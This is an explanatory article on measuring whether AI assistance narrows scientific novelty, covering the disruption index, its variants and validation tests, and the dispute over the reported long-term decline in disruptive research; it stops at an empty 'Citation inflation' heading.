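# Measuring whether AI assistance is making science less novel

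## What it would mean for AI to make science less novel

Hao, Xu and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) that natural scientists who use AI in their research publish 3.02 times as many papers and receive 4.84 times as many citations as those who do not. Yet the papers that use AI, taken together, cover a 4.63% narrower range of topics than the papers that do not.

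The work has since appeared in the journal *Nature*, and it intensified an existing debate over whether papers had been growing less disruptive for decades, since long before chatbots. Researchers try to settle such questions through scientometrics, the quantitative study of research through its publications. They use scientometric indicators, which are numbers computed from publication records, citations or text to describe research. These indicators measure ideas only indirectly, so two studies of "novelty" may have counted quite different things.

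### Citations, databases and embeddings

A citation is a reference from one publication to an earlier one. Papers list their references at the end, and collecting enough of these lists makes it possible to find both the earlier work a paper cites and the later papers that cite it. A paper's reference list is complete at publication, but later papers can keep citing it for decades, so a study has to choose a citation window, the period after publication in which it counts citations (five years, for example). Citation links also do not show whether an author cited a paper because she built on it, because she thinks it is wrong, or because a reviewer asked her to.

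Studies in this literature often use four collections of such records. Web of Science is a commercial database that indexes a selected set of journals. OpenAlex is free and covers far more, including preprints and many small journals, but its records are messier. Researchers built SciSciNet for the study of science itself. It links papers to things like grants and patents and includes several precomputed indicators. PubMed Central, which the US National Library of Medicine runs, archives full texts in biomedicine and the life sciences, so researchers can examine the wording of whole articles as well as their titles, abstracts and references.

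The choice of database matters because gaps in the records can be mistaken for facts about science. Hao and colleagues took 41.3 million papers from OpenAlex, but only 27.4 million of them had intact reference records. A paper whose reference list is missing appears to have drawn on no earlier work. Hao and colleagues checked their patterns against Web of Science to guard against this sort of problem.

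Researchers use embeddings to measure what a paper is about, which its references show only indirectly. A language model converts a text, usually the title and abstract, into a long list of numbers, and is trained to give similar texts similar lists. The numbers work as coordinates, so a computer can calculate the distance between any two papers. Two papers on how bats navigate are close together, and a paper on rusting steel is far from both. Hao and colleagues used a model that gives each paper 768 numbers, so each paper is a point in a 768-dimensional space. Only the distances between papers are informative, because no single dimension has a readable meaning such as "amount of chemistry".

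Those distances depend on how the model was trained. This one was trained on scientific papers and then tuned with citation data, so the distances partly reflect who cites whom and are not a fully independent check on citation measures. The model can also place a new idea close to old papers if it is described in old vocabulary.

### Four different claims

"AI is making science less novel" can mean that individual papers differ less from earlier work, either in their content or in the combination of sources they draw on. Researchers can score novelty in this narrow sense on the day a paper is published, because everything needed for the comparison already exists.

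Less novel science can also mean that papers displace earlier work less. The usual measure is the disruption index, or CD index, which runs from −1 to +1. It is high when later papers cite the paper being scored (the focal paper) without citing the focal paper's own references, on the assumption that researchers who cite only the new work no longer need the old. The index can't be calculated until those citations accumulate. It can also differ from novelty, since an original paper that nobody builds on displaces nothing, and a tidier version of a familiar method may replace its predecessors in later reference lists.

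Another claim is about breadth, meaning the range of topics a set of papers covers together. Breadth applies only to a set, such as all the physics papers of 2025, because it depends on how the papers differ from one another. The claim of a 4.63% contraction is about breadth.

Citation concentration describes attention, specifically how unequally citations are distributed among papers. Suppose ten papers on ten different topics receive 100 citations between them. If each gets ten, attention is perfectly even. If one gets 91 and the others get one each, attention is about as concentrated as it can be without leaving a paper uncited. Breadth is the same in both cases because the papers cover the same ten topics.

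Distinguishing the novelty of individual papers from the range they cover as a group resolves at least one apparent contradiction. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) links AI adoption to higher scores on two measures of novelty and to more citations, while Hao and colleagues report a contraction in the range that papers cover as a group. These findings can both be true, because each paper can be more unusual than average even if the papers cluster in the same areas.

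Suppose ten biologists have each spent a decade on a different topic. Then good AI tools arrive that work best on topics with large datasets, so all ten move to those topics.

| Scientist | Topic for the past decade | Topic after adopting AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | Eel migration | Protein structure |
| B | Lichen growth | Protein structure |
| C | Snake venom | Protein structure |
| D | Soil fungi | Protein structure |
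| E | Bird song | Tumor scans |
| F | Frog skin | Tumor scans |
| G | Coral bleaching | Tumor scans |
| H | Moss reproduction | Gene activity in single cells |
| I | Ant colonies | Gene activity in single cells |
| J | Plant viruses | Gene activity in single cells |

All ten scientists are doing more novel work than before, compared with their own past papers. A's first paper on protein structure, for example, is further from eels than anything A had written before. But the group as a whole now studies three topics instead of ten, and eels are no longer one of them.

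The group's range shrank because all ten moved to the same topic. If they had passed their topics around in a circle, with A taking up lichens and J taking up eels, each would still have done something new to them, and the group would still cover ten topics. Novelty also depends on what a paper is compared with. Protein structure is new to A but hardly new to biology, so A's paper might look ordinary when compared with the whole earlier literature. None of the ten could notice the narrowing by looking at their own work, so surveys that ask scientists whether AI has broadened their research need careful interpretation.

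### Two kinds of AI use

The phrase "papers that used AI" is as ambiguous as "less novel". An AI-augmented paper uses AI in its research method, such as a neural network that classifies cells under a microscope. An LLM-assisted paper was written or prepared with help from a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), whatever its research method. A 2016 paper that used a neural network in its methods but was written without an LLM is only AI-augmented, while a field study of eels whose author used a chatbot to polish the English is only LLM-assisted. Many recent papers are both.

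Hao and colleagues looked for AI-augmented papers by searching titles and abstracts in six natural sciences from 1980 onward. They excluded computer science and mathematics, where researchers build the AI methods themselves. The most common techniques they found included support vector machines, a way of sorting data into classes that became popular in the 1990s, and principal component analysis, a statistical method from 1901. Large language models are also on the list, but Hao and colleagues describe their analysis of the generative period as preliminary. Their result is therefore mostly about several decades of machine learning, and quoting it as a finding about ChatGPT goes beyond their evidence.

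The other kind of use is harder to see. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* acknowledges that some effects, on productivity, communication and style, cannot be measured systematically from publication records. Most journals allow AI help if authors declare it, but few authors do, according to the ethicist Sebastian Porsdam Mann, quoted in the Chinese news report *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026). The hardest case to detect is probably the scientist who takes a research question from a chatbot and then does everything else unaided. The method and prose may show no trace of the chatbot, though this use bears most directly on what science covers.

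### How scientists were using AI in late 2026

Companies that run AI systems have logs of what people ask, so they can see some of what the publication record doesn't show, and see it sooner. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) describes papers and citations as "finalized outputs that arrive with a lag". The team, from Google, Google DeepMind, MIT and several other universities, combined a sample of 15 million interactions with Gemini, Google's family of AI models, with an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized scientific models and a survey of scientists.

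*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists, nearly half of whom said they use some form of AI every day. Only 7.2% said they rarely or never use it. Hall notes that the respondents came from online panels, where frequent AI users may be over-represented. The scientists reported using general language models for analysis, coding and manuscripts, and specialized models for predictions and data in their own domain, with limited overlap between the tasks. They also reported saving almost seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research.

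Survey respondents reported more insights that cross between fields, but also what Codreanu and colleagues call "a tilt toward safer questions". The cross-field insights could make single papers more novel while the safer questions narrow the literature as a whole, as with the ten biologists. But these are people's impressions of their own work and cannot establish either effect. A more concrete result may matter more. Of the respondents, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. When there are more ideas than laboratories can test, the breadth of the literature depends on which ones they choose. If they favor ideas that are cheap to check, the literature could narrow even while researchers propose a wider range of ideas.

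The best figures on who supplies the ideas come from OpenAI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed messages from 1,819 academic scientists across seven fields. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) counts 580,186 scientific messages, sent between August 20 and September 22, 2026. Of the average scientist's messages, 27.7% were for reading and learning, 26.9% were for writing, and 0.4% were requests for AI to carry out a whole research project by itself.

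In the study, 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine ideas. Sending three relevant messages during the study was enough to be counted. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese trade report on the study, breaks down those messages. In about 23% of them, the scientist asked the AI to propose the research question. Scientists supplied the starting point in roughly seven out of ten messages, with 36% giving the AI an idea to improve and 35% giving it a specific question. The remaining 6% fit none of these categories. Liao and colleagues found that scientists often ask AI what to investigate while they are still exploring directions, but typically supply the question themselves once they are developing a specific direction.

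The 23% figure counts idea-related messages, not research projects. A scientist may ask for twenty suggestions and use none, or ask once and spend five years on the answer. Still, Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant whom 许 also quotes, worries that scientists who get ideas from AI will gather on the same popular topics, and the figure is high enough to make that a practical concern. The scientists in the study seem to expect AI to help mainly with speed. According to 智东西, when OpenAI asked why they thought AI would accelerate discovery, 52% of the reasons they gave were about finishing tasks faster and 14% were about exploring a wider range of questions.

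A third company's data suggest one way the crowding could happen. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions with its model Claude. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), usage was heaviest where AI already performs well and did not follow the problems that researchers rank as hardest. This pattern concerns fields and tasks, and it may or may not extend to the choice of topics.

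Google and OpenAI sell the tools they studied, and their samples lean toward people who like those tools. OpenAI drew its scientists from a program that gives free access to its models. Applicants had to describe their research and how they planned to use AI in it, according to OpenAI's announcement of the program, *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. The 68% is therefore probably too high for scientists in general. To protect privacy, OpenAI also had software sort the messages without anyone reading them, so the sorting can't be checked by hand. The reported time savings deserve the most suspicion because they are self-assessed and help the companies sell their tools. The growing backlog and the tilt toward safer questions are somewhat easier to believe because they are less favorable to the product.

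Neither study traces ideas from an AI chat to a published paper. According to 许, Liao told *Nature* that it is still unclear how many AI-generated ideas end up in final papers and what wider influence they have there.

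## How the disruption index works

The disruption index is the usual measure of whether a published idea displaced earlier work, whether a person or an AI suggested it. Funk and Owen-Smith (2017), in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change*, developed the index for patents, to separate inventions that break with earlier technology from inventions that make it more useful. A plain citation count can't do this, because both kinds may be cited heavily. Their example of a break was recombinant DNA, which departed from the older practice of screening huge numbers of compounds for possible drugs. Successive improvements in gasoline refining were their example of the other kind. The index is also called the CD index, after "consolidating" and "destabilizing", the two ends of its scale.

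Patents suit this method because applicants have legal reasons to cite accurately. Leaving out a relevant predecessor can invalidate a patent, and listing irrelevant ones weakens it. Scientists face no such penalty, but Wu, Wang and Evans applied the index to papers in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), published in *Nature* in 2019. They illustrated it with two physics papers that had similar numbers of citations. Bak and colleagues introduced a model of self-organized criticality, the tendency of some systems to reach the brink of sudden change on their own. Most papers that cite it don't cite its references. Davis and colleagues made a Bose-Einstein condensate, an ultracold state of matter, out of sodium atoms. Their paper contributed to a Nobel Prize, but later papers almost always cite it together with the work that came before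 it.

### The formula

To score a focal paper, researchers collect every later paper that cites it or any of its references, and sort them into three groups. F is the number that cite the focal paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both. R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the focal paper. Then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Suppose six later papers cite the focal paper but none of its references, three cite both the focal paper and at least one of its references, and eleven cite only the references. The score is (6 − 3) / (6 + 3 + 11), or 0.15. The last eleven papers bring the score closer to zero without changing its sign. Without them, it would be 3/9, or 0.33.

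R has drawn a lot of criticism. Suppose one of the references is a popular statistics paper, and 980 more papers in unrelated fields cite it. R rises to 991 and the score drops to 0.003, although the people who cite the focal paper have done nothing differently. Bornmann, Devarakonda and colleagues (2019), in *Do disruption index indicators measure what they propose to measure?*, objected to R for this reason. They also pointed out that R is often so large that most papers get nearly the same score. In their sample of 120,179 biomedical papers, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.013 with R and 0.294 without it.

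Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, offer a reason to keep R. They rewrite the index as the product of two numbers. The first is the score without R, which depends only on whether the paper's citers also cite its references. The second is the paper's share of the whole audience, (F + B) / (F + B + R). In the example these are 0.33 and 0.45, which multiply to 0.15. A few of a paper's references usually receive most of the citations. In a sample of 1,000 papers, the most-cited reference alone had about 40% of all citations to the paper's references. Lin, Li and Wu conclude that the index mainly measures whether a paper displaces its most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles.

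Among 22 million papers with at least ten citations, only about 1% had more citations than their most-cited reference. Most scores are therefore very close to zero, and a difference that looks tiny on a scale from −1 to +1 can change a paper's rank substantially.

### Papers with few or no references

If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can cite them, so B and R are both zero and the formula becomes F/F. If nobody has cited the paper, this is 0/0 and the paper has no score. Otherwise it is exactly 1, so an editorial with no references and a single citation scores higher than Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which scores 0.96 by Lin, Li and Wu's calculation.

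Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, recommend excluding these records. They opened the original files of 100 such papers and found that 93 had references that the database had missed. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, object that some important works really cite nothing, such as the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum entanglement. Excluding every paper without references would remove some of the most original ones. The two groups also disagree about how much of the long-term decline in disruption scores these records explain.

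Even among papers that do have references, the length of the list seems to affect the score. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, explain that the more references a paper has, the more likely a later author who cites it is to cite one of them too, which moves the later paper from F to B. A longer list also makes R larger. Across 47 million papers, the average score turned negative at about 11 references and was lowest at around 30. Huang and Xie found the same pattern in citation networks they had shuffled at random, where there was no real disruption to detect.

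Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, reply that they see no consistent relation between the original index and the length of the reference list among papers with the same number of authors. Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, tested the index on 10.7 million papers from another database and found that scores do fall as reference lists get longer, so Huang and Xie are probably right on this point. This matters for the study of AI because a chatbot that helps researchers find more papers to cite could lower their disruption scores without changing their ideas.

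### Variants of the index

Researchers have proposed many corrections to the index. The table applies several to the example paper, assuming that the paper has ten references and that only one of the three papers in B cites five or more of those references.

| Variant | Change to the original | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Original index | None | 0.15 |
| Without R | Drops R from the formula | 0.33 |
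| DI5 | Counts a paper in B only if it cites at least five of the references | 0.28 |
| ND | Divides R by the number of references and does not subtract B | 0.59 |
| mCD | Multiplies the original score by the paper's citation count | 1.35 |

DI5 is based on the idea that one shared reference is weak evidence of a link between two papers, since they may share only a standard lab method. Funk and Owen-Smith themselves proposed mCD, which multiplies the disruption score by the citation count to give more weight to inventions that many people use. *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (2026) points out that citation counts vary far more than disruption scores, so they can dominate the result. A paper with 10,000 citations and a nearly neutral score of 0.001 gets an mCD of 10, while a paper with 50 citations and a score of 0.15 gets only 7.5.

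Huang and Xie's own correction, called 1D, scores the focal paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. Lin, Yang and Wu tried it on the sodium paper by Davis and colleagues. Another team had made the first Bose–Einstein condensate, from rubidium, a few months earlier. The sodium paper scores −0.59 against that team's paper, as expected of work that extends a discovery, but +0.96 against an older, little-cited paper on trapping atoms. Its average across its references is +0.61, compared with −0.55 on the original index.

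The average is positive because a reference with less than half as many citations as the focal paper can never produce a negative score. Suppose the focal paper has 100 citations and one of its references has 40. Even if all 40 papers that cite the reference also cite the focal paper, another 60 cite the focal paper without it, and the score is (60 − 40) / 100, or +0.2. Long reference lists usually contain many such references, so 1D tends to rise with list length, whereas the original index falls. Zhou and colleagues found that list length correlates more strongly with 1D than with the original index. They also found that 1D and ND give review articles higher average scores than original research, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a review.

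The choice of variant can reverse a study's conclusion. Using the original index, Wu and colleagues found that small teams produce more disruptive papers than large ones. Using 1D, Huang and Xie found the opposite. A comparison between papers that used AI and papers that didn't could have the same problem if the two groups had reference lists of different lengths. There is no agreed definition of the index. According to *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025), several definitions are about equally defensible, which is a reason to report results under all of them.

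### The citation window

Many studies use a five-year citation window and call the result CD5. For a paper published on January 1, 1984, they count citing papers published up to January 1, 1989. The fixed window gives older and newer papers the same amount of time to collect citations.

Researchers must wait five years for a complete score. The window for a paper published in March 2025, for example, closes in March 2030. Applying the formula today would score only the paper's first year or two. The index can already describe AI-augmented papers from the 2010s. But no paper published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 will have a complete five-year score until late 2027, so any score published so far for LLM-assisted papers must use a shorter window.

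A paper's disruption score can change with the length of the citation window. Zhou and colleagues compared scores at five and ten years for about 6 million papers and found that, on the original index, more than 60% had a higher score at ten years. When Lin, Li and Wu reran another group's analysis, larger teams looked more disruptive with a five-year window but less disruptive when they extended the window beyond about ten years. They think small teams' papers take longer to attract citations. Huang and Xie, however, found in their uncorrected data that scores fell with team size at every window they tried, from two years to thirty.

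Citation habits also change over the decades, so a score of 0.05 may not mean the same thing in 1960 and 2010. A referee of Park and colleagues' 2023 *Nature* paper on declining disruption doubted that the scores could be compared across decades and asked for an adjustment (*Peer Review File*). *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) makes one such adjustment by ranking each paper only against others from the same year. This method works well for comparing papers that used AI with papers from the same year that didn't, but it can't show whether science as a whole is becoming less disruptive, because the average rank is the same every year by construction.

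### Tests against prizes and expert judgment

If the index works, famous breakthroughs should score higher than ordinary papers. Park and colleagues found that Nobel-winning papers had a mean five-year score of 0.131, compared with 0.040 for the average paper.

The averages don't show that Nobel-winning papers are overrepresented at both ends of the index. Lin, Yang and Wu examined 511 of these papers and found that 21% had negative scores. They also found that Nobel-winning papers were more than ten times as likely as ordinary papers to be among the most disruptive, three to six times as likely to be among the most consolidating, and rarely scored near zero.

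A stricter test uses AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen prize-winning paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Two teams ran this test on the original index in autumn 2026, and Zhou and colleagues also ran it on plain citation counts.

| Recognized papers | Index, Huang and Xie | Index, Zhou and colleagues | Citation count, Zhou and colleagues |
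|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Nobel Prize | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Lasker Awards | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| *Science* breakthroughs of the year | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.99 |

The two teams used different databases and different lists of winners, and they disagree on whether the index does better than chance for the Lasker Awards and the *Physical Review* milestones. Lin, Yang and Wu got 0.78 for the Nobel Prize with another sample. Citation counts did better in every row. Zhou and colleagues also tested eight versions of the index in combination with citation counts, and none improved the results more than trivially except on the Turing Award, where they had only 35 papers.

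These results are weaker evidence against the index than they seem, because prizes reward importance, and important work can consolidate earlier research rather than disrupt it. When Lin, Yang and Wu ranked papers only by how far their scores were from zero, in either direction, the AUC for the Nobel Prize rose from 0.78 to 0.89. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about their own test, comparing it to using a school fitness score to pick out future world champions. Prizes can be used to test whether the index finds major work, but they are a poor test of whether it can tell disruptive work from consolidating work.

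To compare the index with expert judgment, the team that first applied it to papers asked scholars in 2019 to name papers that had disrupted their fields and papers that had developed them. Twenty scholars gave 190 responses. The papers they called disruptive had an average score of 0.21, which is in the top 1%, and those they called developing averaged −0.011. The score separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.83. This is the best evidence that the sign of the score reflects whether a paper disrupts or develops its field, but it comes from twenty people, who had seen the Bak and Davis papers as examples of the two types before they answered.

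Bornmann and colleagues used far more data, from a service in which biomedical experts recommend papers and label them as, for example, a "new finding" or "technical advance". DI5 matched the labels slightly better than the other versions did. But the labels describe novelty, and a paper can be novel without displacing earlier work. Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, raise this problem and also point out that experts can look up citation counts before giving their opinions. Agreement between the experts and the index may therefore arise partly because both draw on citations.

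### Whether a high score means disruption

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, argue that the index detects only a change in what people cite. They give the example of a paper cited by just three later papers, two of which cite none of its references. If nobody else cites those references, the paper scores 0.33, well above the average for Nobel-winning papers. They also reanalyzed data from a 2026 study in *Science* and found that Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%) had the largest shares of papers scoring above zero, compared with 26.9% for China. One explanation they suggest is that researchers in some countries replace internationally known references with local ones that fit local concerns better.

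Requiring a minimum number of citations would deal with the three-citation paper. *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* describes a proposal to call a work revolutionary only if its score is above zero and it has more than about seven citations. A minimum would not help with the local references, because a paper can be widely cited within one country's literature.

Newig, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking scientific progress in the social sciences*, make a more specific case. They describe four ways in which a paper could get a high score without making earlier knowledge obsolete:

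- It gives an old idea a new name, and later authors cite the new name without the older work.
- It becomes so famous that people cite it out of habit or to show which school they belong to.
- It leaves out relevant earlier work, so later authors who rely on it leave that work out too.
- It summarizes earlier research so well that citing the summary is enough.

Newig and colleagues expect these problems to be worst in the social sciences, where many fields are split into groups that pursue their own questions and pay little attention to one another. When sociology takes a "linguistic turn", some scholars adopt the new approach and cite one another, while others carry on as before. The citations may look like a revolution, though nobody has shown the older work to be wrong. Social scientists also cite many books that the databases don't cover, which makes their papers look less connected to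 the past than they are. Newig and colleagues think this helps explain why the social sciences have the highest average scores of the four broad areas in Park and colleagues' 2023 study.

Newig and colleagues present these as hypotheses, and later evidence goes against the one about summaries. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to identify 1.8 million review articles and found that, on the original index, these articles score lower on average than original research. The result covers all fields together, so reviews in the social sciences could still score differently.

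Lin, Li and Wu's work on displacement comes closest to a defense on the other points, although it predates the criticism. They took 49,077 highly cited papers with disruption scores above 0.2 and checked whether each shared a field with its most-cited reference, using a list of 292 fields. They found that 52% did, compared with the 1.4% expected by chance. They infer that disruptive papers tend to give new answers to the same questions as the papers they displace, which would make the displacement real.

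The comparison with chance is a weak test, though, because papers of every kind mostly cite work in their own field. An old idea under a new name would also share a field with the work it renames, so the 52% can't be used to tell a better answer from a relabeled one. Newig and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by checking whether papers that offer a "fresh look" at their subject get unusually high disruption scores. They found more than 4,900 papers that use the phrase, 27% of them in the social sciences, but did not calculate the scores.

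## The reported decline in disruptiveness and the dispute over it

Most people who know the disruption index know it from *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023), which reported that the average score of new research had fallen steeply since the Second World War. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, more than 300 media outlets covered the paper, and it informed congressional hearings and White House speeches.

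The reported decline matters for measuring AI's effect because it covers the years before AI assistance was widespread. If research was already becoming less disruptive, a further fall after 2022 could be a continuation of that trend. But there was no real trend if the reported decline came from faulty records.

### What the 2023 paper found

Park and colleagues scored 25 million Web of Science papers published between 1945 and 2010 and 3.9 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2010. They repeated the main analysis on 20 million papers from four other collections, for a total of 45 million papers. The table shows the fields with the smallest and largest percentage falls among papers and among patents.

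| Field | Average score at the start | Average score in 2010 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, social sciences | 0.52 (1945) | 0.04 | 91.9% |
| Papers, physical sciences | 0.36 (1945) | 0.00 | 100% |
| Patents, computers and communications | 0.30 (1980) | 0.06 | 78.7% |
| Patents, drugs and medical | 0.38 (1980) | 0.03 | 91.5% |

The caption of the paper's main chart gives larger falls for patents, of 93.5% to 96.4%, but the averages in the text fit the smaller figures.

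Scores fell fastest in the early decades. Patent scores seem to have leveled off between 2000 and 2005. Scores for papers in the life and physical sciences declined only modestly after about 1980, while those in the social sciences and technology kept falling. The decline also appeared in *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, and among Nobel-winning papers, so a growing number of weak papers probably doesn't explain it.

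Park and colleagues also looked for the decline in papers' wording, which doesn't depend on citations. They divided the number of different words in each year's titles by the total number of words. Between 1945 and 2010 this ratio fell by 76.5% in the social sciences and 88% in technology, with the other fields in between. New pairs of words became rarer too. Titles from 1950 often used verbs such as "produce", "determine" and "measure", while "improve", "enhance" and "associate" were among the most common in 2010.

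The first of these checks, the ratio of different words to total words, is weaker than it looks because the ratio falls whenever a body of text grows. Ten titles about soil may repeat few words, but ten thousand will repeat "soil" thousands of times. Journals published far more papers in 2010 than in 1945, so the ratio would have fallen even if scientists had kept the same range of interests. The measure of new word pairs has a similar problem, because each pair can be new only once. The change in verbs is harder to explain this way, although fashions in titles change for many reasons.

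Another finding, which got less attention, is that the number of highly disruptive papers published each year hardly changed while the total number of papers grew enormously, so their share fell. On this reading, breakthroughs arrived at about the same rate throughout, and the growth of science added mostly work that consolidates existing knowledge. Park and colleagues suggest there may be a fixed "carrying capacity" for highly disruptive work, but they also point out that the fields producing it changed a lot, so better funding decisions might still increase it.

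They attribute the decline to researchers drawing on a narrower part of existing knowledge. Over the period, papers cited a less diverse set of earlier work, cited their authors' own work more often, and cited older papers. A growing share of citations went to the most-cited 1% of papers. Papers that did more of these things had lower disruption scores. People fear that AI will narrow research in a similar way, which is one reason this older dispute keeps coming up in discussions of AI.

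### Nearly a million papers with the maximum score

The 2023 paper included a histogram of the scores that showed few papers near the top of the scale. Holst and colleagues found that a bug in the plotting software had silently dropped the largest values. When they redrew the histogram, a spike appeared at exactly 1, containing 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents. The 2023 paper had included these in its averages, even though they were missing from its histogram.

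The formula gives a score of exactly 1 to any cited paper with no recorded references. A few such papers can raise an average substantially when most other scores are close to zero. Suppose a database has 100 cited papers from 1950, of which 30 have no recorded references, and 100 from 2010, of which 3 have none. In both years, the papers with references average 0.02. The average for all papers then falls from 0.31 in 1950 to 0.05 in 2010, although the average for papers with references has not changed.

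Holst and colleagues found this pattern in SciSciNet, where 8.9 million of 39.9 million papers scored 1. Of those, 97% had no recorded references. Their share of each year's papers shrank over time, along much the same curve as the reported decline. In Web of Science, the decline almost disappeared when they removed every paper that scored 1. This test is crude because it also removes any paper that correctly scored 1. They used it because the Web of Science data released by the original team didn't include the number of references in each paper.

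Their regression is more informative. It estimates how the score changed from year to year while holding constant other factors, such as the field and the number of references. The 2023 paper had also included a regression, but it assumed that each additional reference changes the score by the same amount, which misses the sudden drop between papers with no references and papers with one. Holst and colleagues added a yes-or-no variable for having no references. The fall between 1944 and 2010 for papers in SciSciNet then shrank from 0.16 to 0.04, and the fall since 1980 for patents shrank from 0.37 to 0.16.

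The added variable also raised the share of the variation in scores that the regression explained from 15% to 95%. In SciSciNet, then, the score mostly reflected whether the database listed any references for a paper.

The title of the critique's 2024 preprint stated that dataset artefacts "are the hidden drivers" of declining disruptiveness. The title of the version that *Nature* published on August 12, 2026 states that they "can partially drive the measured decline in disruption". The later title fits the regression better, since a quarter of the decline in disruptiveness for papers and more than two-fifths of the decline for patents remained after the correction.

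Vincent Ginis, who led the research, used stronger words in a statement from VUB, his university in Brussels. He said that "almost the entire decline" disappears once the errors are corrected. He also said that this shows only that the 2023 study isn't a reliable basis for judging, not that science is becoming more groundbreaking. His team had submitted its critique to *Nature* in 2023 and waited almost three years for it to appear.

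### The same-day reply

*Nature* published a reply by Park and colleagues on the same day. In the preprint of that reply, they apply the critics' regression, including its variable for papers without references, to their own Web of Science data. They still find a fall of 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. For patents since 1980, the fall is 0.155, almost the same as the critics' figure.

Park and colleagues describe the remaining decline of 0.082 as equal to the difference between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one, though by their own figures that difference is slightly larger, at 0.091. The raw averages fell by 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences, so 0.082 is only about a fifth of the decline that made the news. This comparison is rough, because the regression also adjusts for things like team size and the length of reference lists, but it explains how one team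 can say that almost all of the decline disappears while the other says that it is still there.

Park and colleagues also complain that the critics ignored the statistical significance of the decline in their own results. The decline is significant, but with tens of millions of papers, even a trivial one would be, so the size of the decline matters more.

Their objection to the critics' data is more serious. They matched most of the SciSciNet papers to another database with more detailed labels and found that 20% of the matched items weren't research. These included at least 2.8 million editorials, obituaries, corrections and similar items, as well as 1.5 million books and conference proceedings. Among the titles were 456 *For Dummies* guides and several *Captain Underpants* children's books, which have no reference lists that a database could have omitted.

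The falling share of editorials and other non-research items offers another reason why papers without references became rarer, which the critics had attributed to better record-keeping. Among items that SciSciNet labels as journal publications, the non-research share fell from 40% in 1945 to 8% in 2010. Either trend would lower SciSciNet's average disruptiveness score without any change in the research.

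The Web of Science sample differs because the 2023 study kept only research articles. Papers scoring 1 made up 4.3% of that sample, compared with 23.1% in SciSciNet. Park and colleagues also looked up the 100 SciSciNet papers that the critics had checked by hand and found that 48 were in Web of Science, which listed references for 45 of them. The 2023 study had already excluded the other three. The critics' check had shown that 93 of the 100 papers had references.

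So the hand check provides little evidence about errors in Web of Science, the source of the headline result. Errors there are still a concern because the 972,161 papers in the spike came from that database. Checking a random sample of those papers against their original files would be a much better test.

The two teams also disagree about a simulation. The 2023 study shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number each paper made and received, to test whether the decline was larger than chance would produce. Holst and colleagues found that average scores fell in the shuffled networks almost exactly as they did in the real one. A paper without references still has none after the shuffle, so it keeps its score of 1.

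Park and colleagues reply that shuffling also preserves R, the number of papers that cite only the references, so the two averages should move together. When they repeated the comparison with the version of the index that leaves out R, the real scores fell and the shuffled ones stayed flat. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because after a shuffle hardly any paper cites both the focal paper and one of its references, so nearly every score is close to 1 in every year and has little room to fall. Adding each paper's shuffled score to the regression was a better use of the simulation, and it reduced the fall in Web of Science papers from 0.082 to 0.044.

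| Point in dispute | Answer from the other side | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The histogram left out papers scoring 1 | Park and colleagues accept this and say their calculations included the papers | Nothing |
| Papers without references created the decline | A fall of 0.082 remains after the critics' own correction | How much of the remaining fall reflects real change in research |
| Most papers listed without references do have them | Web of Science had the references for 45 of the 48 papers it covered | How many of the 972,161 papers in Web of Science are errors |
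| A fifth of the critics' items are not research | The critics tried keeping only journal and conference papers | Whether that helped, since the journal label also covers editorials |
| The critics relied on the wrong database | The critics say they reconstructed the Web of Science analysis and got the same result | Whether the reconstruction is valid |

The Economist reports that Funk called the reconstruction improper. The Web of Science license kept the original team from releasing the records for individual papers, so outsiders can't easily settle the question.

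The critics have shown that nobody should quote falls of 90% or 100% as the change in how disruptive research is, but missing references don't account for the whole decline, as the original team demonstrated.

### Citation inflation

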